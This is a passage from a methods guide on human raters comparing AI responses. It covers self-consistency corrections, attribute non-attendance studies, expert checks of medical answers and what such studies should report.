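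This correction is wrong when all the raters share a blind spot, because it removes the randomness in their choices but not the mistake they all made. If every rater overlooks accuracy in the ibuprofen pair, 29% choose A and self-consistency is about 59%. The formula then gives a corrected share of about zero, as if everyone preferred B.

The correction also assumes that raters don't remember the repeated pair and that they are equally consistent on all pairs, and both assumptions need checking for AI responses. None of the 9,472 people in Clayton's surveys reported noticing the repeated question, but a rater may well remember a pair of long answers about ibuprofen, which would make the correction too small. Clayton and colleagues also found that self-consistency hardly varied with the options on offer, whereas raters of AI responses seem to repeat strong preferences more often than slight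 ones. Researchers with enough repeats should therefore estimate self-consistency separately for easy and hard pairs.

### When modelling ignored attributes changes the conclusion

A latent-class model can estimate how much people value an attribute when they do consider it. Using one changes the conclusions more in some choice experiments than in others.

Lagarde (2012), in *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, studied how healthcare providers in Ghana might respond to new clinical guidelines. Fewer than 3% appeared to consider every attribute, and most considered only one or two. Accounting for the ignored attributes changed some estimates of willingness to pay, which express trade-offs between attributes in money, but it didn't change the model's predictions of what people would choose.

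*Non-attendance to attributes in environmental choice analysis* (Scarpa and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on landscape improvements in Ireland. In it, willingness to pay also depended on the model, and was significantly higher on average when the researchers assumed that people considered every attribute.

*Accounting for Attribute-Level Non-Attendance in a Health Choice Experiment* (Erdem, Campbell and Hole, 2015) allows for people who consider an attribute but ignore some of its levels. Allowing for this fitted people's choices about health services substantially better, and changed the estimates of willingness to pay and the predicted choices. A rater of AI responses might notice dangerous errors but ignore small ones.

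The results for predictions may differ because a model that leaves out non-attendance can predict familiar kinds of comparison well but fail on larger differences. In the earlier example where 40% of raters ignore accuracy, a model in which all raters give accuracy the same weight correctly predicts that the more accurate response wins 73% of comparisons. If the difference in accuracy doubles, the model predicts 88%, but the true share is only 79%, because the raters who ignore accuracy still choose at random.

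A developer who only wants to know which of two similar AI models people will prefer may need only a simpler statistical model, which assumes that raters considered every attribute. Accounting for missed attributes matters more when estimating how much accuracy people would give up for clarity. Even then, as Hess and colleagues showed, some of the people classed as ignoring accuracy may just care little about it.

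### Collecting the missing judgement

If a study needs accuracy ratings and most raters didn't check accuracy, the best remedy is to have an expert check it. A pharmacist who takes 6.9 minutes per pair would need 115 hours to check 1,000 pairs as long as the ibuprofen example. Three ordinary raters, who know less about medicines, would need a total of 450 hours to rate every pair again under the redesigned task.

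The researcher can start by having the pharmacist check 100 random pairs, which takes about 11.5 hours. If the preferred answer contains a dangerous error in 20 of them, the rest are worth checking. If it does in only two, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so in a study of medical safety the researcher might have the rest checked too.

The researcher then has to decide how the new judgements affect the result. For medical answers, a sensible rule is that an answer with a dangerous error loses to one without, and the original ratings stand for all other pairs. For everyday preferences, it is more informative to report both findings, as in "raters preferred B, but B contains a dangerous error". Changing the original choice to A would hide that people found B more appealing.

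### What to report

Readers can judge whether raters might have missed something only if the study describes the task and its checks. The example entries below are for an invented study of medical answers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributes | The overall choice came first, followed by separate questions about accuracy, clarity and tone. |
| Text length | The median answer had 600 words, and the longest had 900. |
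| Comparisons per rater | Each of 100 raters judged four ordinary pairs, one planted pair and one repeat. |
| Time spent | The median was 6.1 minutes per comparison, and reading every word takes about 5.2 minutes. |
| Agreement per attribute | Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for accuracy, 0.55 for clarity and 0.30 for tone. |
| Repeats | Raters made the same choice in 72 of 100 repeats, about 30 minutes after the original. |
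| Planted differences | Raters chose correctly in 39 of 50 pairs with an early error and 25 of 50 with a late one. |
| Exclusions | The study dropped six of 106 recruits for finishing in under 15 minutes, under a rule set in advance. Including them changed A's share from 59% to 58%. |
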